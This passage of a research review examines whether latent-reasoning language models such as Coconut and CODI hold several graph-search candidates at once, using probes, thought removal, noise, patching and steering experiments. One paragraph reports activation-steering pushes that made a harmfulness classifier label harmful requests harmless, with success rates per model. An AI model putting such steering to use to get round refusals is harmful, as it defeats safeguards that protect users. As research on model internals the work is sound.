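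A probe could also pass all these tests by recognising familiar combinations instead of individual nodes. To check for this, the experimenter can train the probe without any question where B and C are on the frontier together, then test it on those questions. A vocabulary of 40 names gives only 780 pairs, so it is easy to hold some back. The experimenter can also hold the same pairs back from the model's own training. The theory predicts success in both cases. Zhu and colleagues analyse training with a simplified model that has one adjustable attention strength for each node and none for pairs of nodes, so whatever it learns about B applies to every set that contains B.

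Measures based on entropy need a noise baseline, because a vector with no information can look as if it holds every candidate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of randomly chosen token embeddings to the language model Pythia-1B and to an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained copy's entropy stayed near the maximum. For the same reason, when Seddik and Fard count the plans a thought supports, they exclude questions where it supports none. This removes the extreme cases, but thoughts that support every plan very weakly can still score highly.

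A probe can score well even on a model that lacks the supposed mechanism. Jerpelea trained a second transformer on text where the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn. A probe for the probabilities of the eight states explained 49 percent of their variation in the ring-trained model and 41 percent in the second. Most of the score came from recognising the current direction in the text. Without the second model, the probe would have seemed to measure knowledge of the ring.

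### Beliefs as weighted sums

Next-word uncertainty is the hardest alternative to rule out, because a network can also represent uncertainty as a weighted sum. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer only on the symbols produced by a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three with every new symbol. Together, the three probabilities are called a belief state. Because they add up to one, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the model's hidden vectors recovered these points, including the fractal pattern that the theory predicts for them.

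A belief of 50 percent in each of two states is the average of the vectors for those states. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied such sums in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of one biased die from a fixed collection, and the model had to infer which die it was. They found that the hidden vector contains a weighted sum of one learned vector per die, plus a part for the latest roll. The weights are close to the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose two dice are equally likely, and one rolls a six with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.1. If the first roll is a six, the weights should move from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25.

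This kind of belief meets much of the definition of superposition because one vector holds several candidates on a single input, a probe can recover each of them, and the model uses their weights to predict the next roll. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that a belief state has to cover all possible future sequences, so it contains more than the probabilities of the next token. Only one die produced the rolls, so evidence for one candidate counts against the others. In graph search, nodes B and C are both reachable from A, and nothing the model learns about C makes B less reachable.

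An experimenter could use this difference to tell a belief from a stored set by changing the two candidate answers in the six-node graph from E and F to D and F. The frontier after one step would still be {B, C}, but the path to the answer would go through B instead of C. The thought should stay the same if it stores the reachable set, but shift weight from C to B if it predicts the next node on the solution path. Zhu and colleagues' trained model probably falls in between, since it gives extra weight to the optimal node but keeps the others.

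Ordinary next-word prediction can produce a sum of b and c without any search. When the context doesn't determine whether B or C comes next, as in the question about Alex, a model does best to split its probability between them. In GPT-2, an even split requires the final vector to have equal and large inner products with b and c, and a multiple of b + c has them.

In Coconut, however, the program feeds this final vector back into the model. If the model then follows the edges from both B and C, the vector that encoded a prediction about the next word also stores the frontier of a search. The same vector can therefore be a belief or a search superposition, depending on how the model uses it next. In the six-node graph, a search should add both D and E to the second thought. If only E appears, the model was uncertain between B and C for one step but didn't search both branches.

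Training a vector to match another vector can also produce an average. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) studies models that predict the hidden representation of missing text instead of the text itself. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean, the average of the possible targets weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the target is b half the time and c half the time. Always predicting b gives an error of 0 or 2, for an average of 1. Predicting (b + c)/2 gives an error of 0.5 every time, which is lower on average even though the target is never (b + c)/2.

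Dinh and Vo point out that this average need not correspond to any sensible completion. They trained matching models on images and on text, and the text model's representations became unstable and lost their variety. They argue that nearby parts of an image leave little doubt about a missing patch, whereas a gap in a sentence can be filled in many ways. The result applies to a latent-reasoning method only if the method trains its thoughts to match target vectors by squared error. Coconut gives its thoughts no target, so averages there could instead come from next-word prediction.

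Output probabilities can also favour one answer early on, before the hidden vectors settle on one. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, which studied Coconut and CODI on arithmetic and common-sense questions. A low effective number of candidates at the output therefore doesn't prove that a hidden vector holds only one.

### The search pattern without feedback

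Hao and colleagues' case for search relied on output probabilities that were spread over several nodes at first and moved to the correct ones later. Aswal and colleagues tested whether this pattern requires continuous thoughts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on ProsQA in several ways:

- Coconut, with the usual curriculum.
- Pause tokens in place of the fed-back vectors, with the same curriculum and the same number of positions.
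- Mixed stages, which is Coconut with a perturbed curriculum. At each update there is a 30 percent chance that the model trains on a stage other than the scheduled one.
- CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into hidden vectors and has no staged curriculum.
- Written steps, with no latent training.

They also tested base GPT-2, which had not been trained on the task. After k thoughts, they added the word "Every", which begins a written step, and calculated the probability of each node k links from the start. With no thoughts, they tested the nodes one link away, as they did after one thought.

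The table gives the entropy of these probabilities, where 1 means an even split among the candidates and 0 means one candidate has all the probability. The number after the slash is the percentage of questions on which the most probable candidate leads to the answer.

| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause tokens | Mixed stages | CODI | Written steps | Base GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 / 64 | 0.51 / 65 | 0.44 / 91 | 0.34 / 64 | 0.16 / 84 | 0.58 / 81 |
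| 1 | 0.47 / 65 | 0.51 / 65 | 0.46 / 91 | 0.33 / 64 | 0.15 / 84 | 0.33 / 69 |
| 2 | 0.48 / 63 | 0.48 / 72 | 0.32 / 89 | 0.32 / 51 | 0.24 / 71 | 0.37 / 56 |
| 3 | 0.26 / 85 | 0.23 / 89 | 0.37 / 87 | 0.22 / 67 | 0.26 / 65 | 0.39 / 51 |
| 4 | 0.14 / 93 | 0.13 / 97 | 0.38 / 71 | 0.19 / 79 | 0.27 / 70 | 0.40 / 58 |

Coconut shows the pattern that Hao and colleagues described, but the model with pause tokens shows it just as clearly. Since that model never feeds a vector back, the pattern can't be evidence of feedback. The mixed-stages model does feed vectors back but shows the opposite pattern. It gives the candidates a total probability of 0.97 after one thought, and both the total and the share of correct choices fall at greater depths. CODI shows the same pattern as Coconut, but weakly. Base GPT-2 gives the candidates almost no probability, with a total of 0.07 without thoughts and 0.01 after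 one.

Aswal and colleagues also note that the total probability of the candidates stays close to the probability of those that lead to the answer. In the mixed-stages model after one thought, the candidates have a total probability of 0.97, of which 0.85 is on nodes that lead to the answer. That leaves only 0.12 for the competing wrong candidates that superposition requires.

Their figures raise further doubts about the readout. In both Coconut and the pause-token model, the candidates' total probability rounds to 0.00 with no thoughts or one. The early entropy of about 0.5 therefore describes how the model divides a negligible amount of probability, which is weak evidence that it holds several candidates at once. These models were probably about to give the answer instead of writing a step. When Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts in sample questions with the logit lens, the top token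 at every position was the marker that introduces the answer. Cui and colleagues found the same tendency on arithmetic and removed it by mixing earlier stages into the training. The perturbed curriculum also mixes stages, so its reversed pattern may only mean that the model still writes steps after few thoughts.

The change over time is also hard to interpret, because the nodes under test change with the number of thoughts. Only the comparison between no thoughts and one uses the same nodes, and Coconut's figures barely change there. Later thoughts come with deeper nodes, which are closer to the answer and easier to judge. Aswal and colleagues found that 98.7 percent of the variation in the pause-token model's hidden vectors was between questions. These vectors hardly change from one pause to the next, so the falling entropy probably comes largely from the change of nodes.

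In the same analysis, 99.1 percent of the variation in the mixed-stages model depended only on the step number and 0.4 percent only on the question. The small remainder could still contain information about the graph, but a probe that didn't subtract the average for each step would mostly measure what is the same for every graph.

Base GPT-2 picked a node leading to the answer on 81 percent of questions without thoughts, more often than Coconut did. It had no training on the task, so this is unlikely to come from search. Cheng and Zhang offer a possible reason. In ProsQA, the first nodes on the way to the right answer tend to have more outgoing edges and fewer incoming ones than the alternatives. The statements have the form "Every X is a Y", so a node with many outgoing edges often comes right after the word "Every". GPT-2 may be continuing that pattern. This bias could also explain part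 of the extra weight that Zhu and colleagues' model gives to optimal nodes.

Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and more recent model. Pause tokens again reproduced the pattern, but the perturbed curriculum no longer reversed it. On arithmetic, they counted how often a single position decoded to two or more intermediate results. In GPT-2, the rate was 23.1 percent with pause tokens and 10.7 percent with Coconut. In Llama, it was 18.1 percent with pause tokens and 29.0 percent with Coconut. Several results can therefore be readable at one position without fed-back vectors.

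### Controls on models trained from scratch

All of Aswal and colleagues' models started from pretrained networks, but the best evidence for superposition comes from models trained from scratch, and there is good reason to expect a different result for these. Pause tokens add positions but no depth, since information still passes through each layer only once. GPT-2 small may have enough layers to find the answer in a single pass, but Zhu and colleagues' model has only two, and each continuous thought gives it another pass through both. A two-layer model with pause tokens could not follow a four-link path one step at a time.

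Cheng and Zhang come closest to running the same comparison from scratch. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on 400,000 questions like those in ProsQA, with paths of three to six links. One version answered directly, one wrote out its steps, one used six pause tokens, and two used continuous thoughts. One of the continuous-thought versions could attend only to its thoughts, not the question, when it answered. On new questions of the same length, both continuous-thought versions were nearly perfect, and the pause-token version was only slightly less accurate.

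To test whether the hidden vectors followed the search, Cheng and Zhang measured how much the hidden vectors differed between pairs of questions and how much the frontiers differed. If the vectors encode the frontier, the two differences should be correlated. They calculated this correlation for every step and every depth in the graph. In the latent models, the strongest correlation moved to later steps as the depth increased, which is what a forward search would produce. The pause-token and direct models showed almost no such progression. None of the models showed a consistent pattern of searching backwards from the candidate answers.

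The pause-token model seems to have used the number of incoming edges as a shortcut, since correct answers in these graphs tend to have fewer than wrong ones. When Cheng and Zhang redirected one or two edges to reverse this, without changing the path or the right answer, the accuracy of the pause-token and direct models changed sharply. The latent models' accuracy changed much less. They also did better on paths of seven to twelve links, longer than any in their training.

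Here the frontier pattern does depend on feeding vectors back, unlike in Aswal and colleagues' experiments. But the two comparisons differ in more than pretraining. Aswal and colleagues trained their pause-token model with the staged curriculum, which trains it to name the next node after each number of pauses. The curriculum could have produced the pattern in the fine-tuned control. Cheng and Zhang used no curriculum and trained their pause-token and latent models without solution steps. The readouts were also different, since one comparison used output probabilities and the other used similarities between hidden vectors.

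Cheng and Zhang's comparison also can't distinguish a stored frontier from a single stored node. If a model kept just one frontier node per question, two questions with similar frontiers would still share that node more often than two questions with different frontiers, so the correlation would still be positive. The analysis supports a forward search, but doesn't show how many branches one vector holds.

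Nobody appears to have published the full set of controls for a model trained from scratch. The experiment would need the two-layer model of Zhu and colleagues, a version with pause tokens and the same curriculum, and a version with mixed stages. For each question, the experimenter would compare the weakest frontier node on a wrong branch with unreachable nodes that appear equally often in the question. If the nodes on wrong branches stood out only in the models that feed vectors back, and their children appeared one step later, none of the five simpler explanations would account for the result.

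## Whether the model uses the stored candidates

A probe can recover a candidate that the model never uses. In the six-node graph, the first thought might hold B and C while the layers that produce the answer compute it from the question instead. Alternatively, those layers might attend to the thought but read something other than the candidates, since each head reads only the directions that its own matrices pick out.

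Arithmetic steps can be decoded from a model's latent thoughts, but it is unclear whether the model uses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, searched the thoughts of fine-tuned models for worked solutions to GSM8K problems, such as 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. They looked for each result and its operands, in the right order, among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent position. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, they found a complete solution for 93 percent of correctly answered problems, counting numbers from the question as possible operands. When they changed numbers in the question, the decoded results usually changed to match. They don't claim that the model uses these steps, because they changed the question and not the thoughts.

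The coarsest test of whether a model uses its thoughts is to delete them all.

### Removing every thought

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran this latent-removal test on GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They fine-tuned each model on ProsQA with Coconut, deleted the thoughts, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidate answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

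| Fine-tuned model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

No model lost more than one point. Whatever a probe finds in these thoughts, the models can choose the right category without it.

Models trained from scratch behave very differently. The next table gives the single runs that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report in their main text, and then averages over three runs.

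| Layers | With thoughts | Without | With, three runs | Without, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 |

Lost information can't fully explain the drop from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. A model with no information about the graph would still score 50 percent by picking one of the two candidates at random. To score 13.8 percent, the model must either pick the wrong candidate more often than the right one, which would require information about which is right, or often name something that isn't a candidate. The second is more likely, because the narrowest models scored only 25 to 41 percent even with their thoughts, which suggests that the scoring allowed any token as an answer.

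The training explains why a model might do this. These models learn to use i thoughts to name the i-th node on the path, so the number of thoughts also determines which node they should name. This rule doesn't cover questions with no thoughts, so the model may answer them with a node near the start of the path. The test would count that as wrong even if the model could have chosen correctly between the candidates.

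Of the 80.7 points that the two-layer model lost, 36.2 are below the level of guessing and need an explanation like this one. The other 44.5 may also overstate how much the thoughts help. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model scored about 75 percent when trained to answer with no reasoning steps, so a fairer estimate of the benefit is about 20 points. That is still large enough to be good evidence that a two-layer model needs the extra passes. Scoring only the two candidates against each other, as in the fine-tuned test, would give a cleaner estimate.

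Aswal and colleagues ran the removal test on the same fine-tuned GPT-2 models they had checked for search patterns, including the pause-token and mixed-stages controls.

| Model | ProsQA | Without thoughts | GSM8K | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

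Coconut seems to depend heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic, but some of the drop in accuracy without them probably comes from the unfamiliar input. Its 7.7 percent accuracy without thoughts is less than half of the 16.8 percent that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a GPT-2 trained to answer GSM8K problems immediately. The mixed-stages model improved without thoughts, almost matching the 41.9 percent of a model that writes out its steps. Its training kept returning to earlier stages, including full written solutions, so it probably writes the solution out when it has no thoughts. Deleting the thoughts can therefore change how a model answers, which can raise or lower its accuracy.

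### Stopping early and matching the training data

Dilgren and Wiegreffe shortened the latent phase of their Coconut and CODI models, which normally take six thoughts. They inserted the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five thoughts and forced an answer. They then recorded how many thoughts the model needed before it settled on its usual answer.

On ProsQA and ProntoQA, the latent models rarely needed any of their thoughts, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 percent of them. On GSM8K, every model needed some of its steps, though the latent models needed a smaller share. Li and colleagues ran a similar test and found that GSM8K answers kept becoming available up to the sixth thought, while most answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, appeared within the first few.

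Even if the thoughts are unnecessary on ProsQA, differences in training could explain why Coconut does so much better than a model that answers at once. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0 percent and the direct-answer model scored 76.0 percent. Coconut learned from written solutions in its early stages, whereas the direct-answer model saw only questions and answers. Coconut also trained for 50 passes over the data, compared with 25 for the direct-answer model.

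To remove these differences, they trained each model to answer in three modes: immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts (the latent mode). A marker in the input selected the mode, so all three used the same weights and training data. The table shows how many percentage points the latent mode gained over answering immediately.

| Method and base model | ProsQA | ProntoQA | GSM8K |
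|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +5.9 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |

The advantage on the logic tasks almost disappears, so it came from training and not from extra computation at test time. The last column is more surprising, because latent-only models do worse on arithmetic without their thoughts, yet in three of the four jointly trained models, thoughts added less than a point or made the results worse. A model can thus come to depend on its thoughts without gaining much from them. Written steps beat the latent mode on GSM8K by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

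One limitation is that the direct-answer mode may have learned from the other two, since all three share their weights. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also point out that a model might still search while it reads the question, or use its thoughts for search when they are present. Their results show only that the model doesn't need the thoughts to do well.

### Editing the graph

A fine-tuned model might search the graph in a single pass over the question, without needing thoughts. If so, its answer should change when the graph does. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this with small edits to ProsQA questions. In the six-node graph, for example, replacing C → E with C → F would make F reachable and E unreachable, changing the right answer from E to F. Jin, Yang and Wang used breadth-first search to confirm that each edit reversed the answer, and found a suitable edit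 for 405 of the 500 test questions.

The model that wrote out its steps switched to the new answer on 72.5 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The corresponding rate was 16.6 percent for Coconut, 3.8 percent for CODI and 0.3 percent for a model that answered immediately. All four were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

Jin and colleagues tested Coconut late in its training with two kinds of edit to the same 345 questions. Accuracy was 96.8 percent when the edit left the answer unchanged and 20.9 percent when it reversed the answer, so the model didn't fail simply because a question had been edited. It seems to rely on features of the question that survive a change to one link, such as the numbers of incoming and outgoing edges that Cheng and Zhang identified as cues. Most of its answers can't be based on a stored set of reachable nodes, because changing a single link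 would have changed that set.

As Jin and colleagues moved Coconut from the second stage of the curriculum through the third, its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent while its responses to the edits fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. Delaying the next stage also delayed this fall. Training the thoughts against individual reasoning steps made the model more responsive in later stages. The model apparently follows the path while it still has to write part of it, and then learns to answer without it.

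### Noise and substitutes

Cui and colleagues left the thoughts in place but corrupted them after the last latent step by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to every entry. For GPT-2, this noise has a typical length of 100 × √768, or about 2,770, while the latent embeddings have an average length of 24, so the original content is lost. In models that write out their steps, they did the same to the last written token before the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the noise.

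| Method | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 → 89.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 20.6 |
| CODI | 80.8 → 80.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 27.5 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 → 75.6 | 100.0 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 56.0 → 10.1 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 → 46.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 |
| Written steps | 81.0 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 61.7 → 0.0 |

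The ProsQA results agree with the removal test. Most latent models lose little accuracy when their thoughts are corrupted, so their answers don't depend much on those thoughts. On GSM8K they lose far more, though Coconut with Llama keeps over half of its accuracy.

The comparison with written steps exaggerates the difference. On ProsQA, the accuracy of the written-steps models falls to almost zero, although guessing would give 50 percent. The noise must have stopped them from producing a valid answer, so the drop is a poor measure of how much information the corrupted token carried.

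SIM-CoT and CoLaR both give the thoughts explicit targets. SIM-CoT trains each thought so that a decoder can recover a written step from it. Only CoLaR falls to near-chance accuracy on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes models rely on their thoughts. But CoLaR's targets come from a single written solution, so a model trained on them could rely on its thoughts without holding several candidates.

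Jin and colleagues used gentler substitutes, replacing all of the thoughts with zeros, with the average thought at the same position, or with noise of the same length as the original. By the end of training on ProsQA, none of the three changed many of the GPT-2 models' answers. But in CODI with Llama, zeros changed 36.9 percent of answers, while the average changed 0.4 percent and noise 1.4 percent. All three substitutes remove any information the thoughts held about the particular question, so most of the zeros' effect must come from giving the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

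This matters for experiments that use only zeros. Li and colleagues set one thought at a time to zero and counted how many answers changed. On GSM8K, the share of changed answers reached 10 to 20 percent or more for several models, often peaking at one of the middle thoughts. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly stayed below 10 percent. They conclude that different thoughts have different functions, but some thoughts may just be more sensitive to an unusual input.

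They also measured how changing one thought affected the answer the model would give if it stopped at a later thought. In models that write their steps, each step mainly affected the next one. In latent models, an early thought often had its largest effect several steps later, and in Coconut this was often at the last step. A breadth-first search should look more like the written steps, because the nodes in one thought determine which nodes the next one adds. But these measurements come from arithmetic problems, and a model could use its thoughts differently on a graph.

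The format of the answer may explain part of the contrast between arithmetic and logic. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. In one, the model had to write the number, and in the other it chose between the right number and a wrong one. As training progressed, replacing the thoughts changed more answers when the model wrote the number and fewer when it chose between two. ProsQA always offers two options, which may make it easier for a model to answer without its thoughts.

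### Swapping thoughts between questions

A thought from another question is a more natural substitute than noise. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used four models with seven to eight billion parameters, each first fine-tuned on ProntoQA. For comparison, they also swapped the written steps of models that reason in words.

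| Model | Written steps: accuracy | Answers changed | Coconut: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping a question's thoughts for those from a different question changed between 8 and 23 percent of answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A question's own thoughts were barely more useful than those from another question.

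Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models into answering harmful requests. They trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests by their hidden vectors, then applied the smallest push that made the classifier label a harmful request harmless. Pushing the written reasoning tokens worked in 50.0 percent of cases for LLaMA 3 8B and 57.9 percent for LLaMA 2 7B, while pushing the continuous thoughts worked in 5.0 and 0 percent. The difference was smaller for Qwen, at 11.9 percent for the tokens and 9.6 percent for the thoughts. In a similar test, they tried to give the answers a cheerful personality, and pushing the thoughts again had almost no effect.

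These results are only weak evidence about search. The models learned to produce thoughts on a logic task, so there is no particular reason for the thoughts to represent harmfulness or personality. There are also only five thoughts to intervene on, while a written solution usually has many more tokens.

In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Coconut models use shortcuts. They made some options correct more often than others in multiple-choice training data. They also took questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, and added passages related to the correct answer. The models consistently picked up on these patterns. This fits the results on edited graphs, but the experiments test how the model answers rather than what the thoughts contribute.

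### Restoring thoughts and finding sensitive directions

Removal can also fail to detect thoughts that the model uses, because a model may have two ways to reach the same answer. In the six-node graph, it might find E through the stored C and also by working backwards from E in the question. If an experimenter deletes the thoughts, the second route still gives the right answer, even though the model normally uses both. Aswal and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overlooked such backup circuits when they classified thoughts as used or unused.

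They therefore tested the thoughts while they were present, with a method called causal tracing. It needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original question.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives another question with a different answer.
3. In the patched run, it receives the second question again, but the experimenter replaces the hidden vector at one position and layer with the one from the clean run.

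If the replaced vector carries information that determines the answer, the output should move back towards that of the clean run. The measure is

recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over the tokens of the answer. If the corrupted run is at a distance of 4 from the clean run and the patch reduces this to 1, the recovery is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the patch restores the original output completely, 0 means that it has no effect, and a negative value means that it makes the output worse.

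On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues restored much of the original output by patching in vectors from the question. Patching in thoughts, one at a time or all together, restored essentially none of it in any of the four latent and control models. On GSM8K, patching single thoughts had small effects, but patching all of them together gave the strongest recovery of any position in Coconut, the mixed-stages model and CODI. In these three models, the patched thoughts could override a question that contained different numbers.

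The ProsQA test may miss the effect of the stored candidates even in a model that uses them to search. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the model clearly favors a node only if it is both a candidate in the question and stored in the last thought. Suppose the thought comes from a question about lempus and scrompus, and the new question asks about two other categories. No node then meets both conditions, so patching in the thought can't restore "lempus" as the clear answer, even though the model uses the thought to answer. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because a model can write a number that never appears in the question.

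A fairer test would use two questions with the same names and candidates but a different link. Jin and colleagues swapped their Coconut model's thoughts between the original and edited questions and found that this rarely changed the answer. But the model usually gave the same answer to both questions, so there was often no difference in answers for the swap to transfer.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the parts of a thought that matter most. For each question, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. They collected these gradients over many questions and kept the few main directions that accounted for 95 percent of them. If B is a matrix with these directions as its columns, the intervention replaces the thought h with

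h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

An α of 0 removes the thought's component along these directions, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. The control applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

On GSM8K, removing the sensitive component lowered accuracy in every model, while removing a random one had no effect. On ProsQA, removal made no difference, but strong amplification did change answers. In Coconut and the pause-token model, amplification along the sensitive directions changed many more ProsQA answers than amplification along random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use thoughts to varying degrees, and that even thoughts that seem unused still have some influence.

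That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the model uses stored candidates. The experiment amplified the component by up to 100 times, and a model may respond to a change that large in a way it never would to its own continuous thoughts. The pause-token model also responded, although it has no continuous thoughts in which to store candidates.

Their analysis of how thoughts change from step to step is more informative. For Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model on ProsQA, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any function they trained to predict it. In a search, each thought should differ from the last because it adds new nodes. In the construction, for example, the first and second thoughts in the six-node graph have an inner product of only 0.77, where identical thoughts would have 1. The fine-tuned models' thoughts changed in a more structured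 way only within the sensitive directions.

### Steering early thoughts

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They describe early thoughts as "critical causal hubs" that store reasoning steps and that an experimenter can steer. The table shows how often each intervention changed the model's answer.

| Intervention | Answers changed (%) |
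|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 |
| Rotate an early thought towards the answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early thought one step along the gradient | 24.1 |
| Insert the thoughts from another problem | 2.5 |
| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0 |

The two targeted edits kept the thought vector's length the same and made the correct answer more probable. They show that the model responds to its thoughts, as Aswal and colleagues also found. But the gradient edit uses the correct answer to decide which way to move the vector, so it adds information that the thought may not have had. This edit changed twice as many answers as deleting every thought did, and that effect probably reflects the edit more than the thought's original content.

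The evidence that early thoughts are especially important is also thin. Keeping the first thought reduces the share of changed answers only from 10.7 to 8.7 percent. Inserting another problem's thoughts changes even fewer answers, which suggests that the thoughts contain little about the specific problem. Chang and colleagues argue that the inserted thoughts transfer a plan, because the output shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases. But chance would produce about 50 percent if a shift either way were equally likely.

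The evidence that models use specific stored content is better for arithmetic. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues found that CODI's third and fifth thoughts held the first two intermediate results in three-step problems. Patching those vectors confirmed that the model needed them. However, these thoughts hold successive results of a single calculation, so the finding supports a sequence of committed states at least as well as it supports superposition.

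### Removing a single node

All of these interventions change a whole thought, or a part of it that may have nothing to do with individual nodes. The most direct test of superposition is to remove one stored node and see what happens to the nodes that the search would reach from it. If h is the thought and u is the node's embedding, scaled to length 1, the edit is

h − (h · u) u

This sets the inner product with that node to zero. In the construction, the inner products with all other nodes stay the same because the embeddings are perpendicular. Under the construction's rules, edits to the first thought should have the following effects on the six-node graph.

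| Edit to thought 1 | Nodes in thought 2 | Answer after two thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | E |
| Remove B | A, B, C, E | E |
| Remove C | A, B, C, D | E and F tie |
| Remove F, which is not stored | A, B, C, D, E | E |
| Add F | A, B, C, D, E, F | E and F tie |

Removing B should eliminate D from the next thought and leave E, while removing C should eliminate E and leave D. A single uncertain prediction wouldn't produce this pattern. Neither would a state that holds only C, because removing B from it would have no effect.

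The test has to include the next thought as well as the answer. C returns in thought 2 because the first thought still contains A, and the model follows the edge from A to C again. One more thought would then restore E, and the model would answer correctly despite the edit. An experimenter who checked only the final answer after several thoughts could wrongly conclude that the stored C had no role. This may matter less in trained models, where little of the start node remains after one step, although a model could also recover C by attending to the start node in the question.

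Overlapping embeddings cause a different problem. Suppose that the embeddings b and c have length 1 and an inner product of 0.3, and that the thought is b + c. Its inner product with each is 1.3. Removing everything along c reduces the inner product with b to 0.91, so the edit meant to remove C also removes 30 percent of the signal for B. One solution is to estimate the weights of all the nodes together and subtract only C's share, which here would leave b. A control edit of the same size along an unreachable node's embedding would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the vector.

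An exploratory project tried the opposite intervention, adding a node, on Zhu and colleagues' trained two-layer model. The researcher used artificial graphs in which the wrong candidate lay three links beyond an unreachable node, and added that node's embedding to the starting vector of the search. The new node joined the frontier, and the search continued from it towards the wrong candidate. Adding a vector as long as the thought itself did not change which candidate had the larger inner product with the final thought. Stronger additions could give the wrong candidate the larger inner product on average, but results varied widely between graphs, and the difference shrank when the addition was very strong.

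This is some of the best evidence that a trained model acts on individual nodes in its thoughts, because adding one node had the specific effect that the theory predicts. But the researcher measured inner products and never checked the model's written answer. Some node embeddings overlapped, and the unreachable node already had some weight before the addition. On larger graphs, the model failed even without intervention. Most importantly, a model that follows a node someone adds may not rely on the nodes it stored itself.

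The same project tried keeping only the strongest node in each thought and removing the rest. If the model needed the other candidates, this should have hurt performance whenever the strongest node was on the wrong branch. The results were too noisy to show a clear effect.

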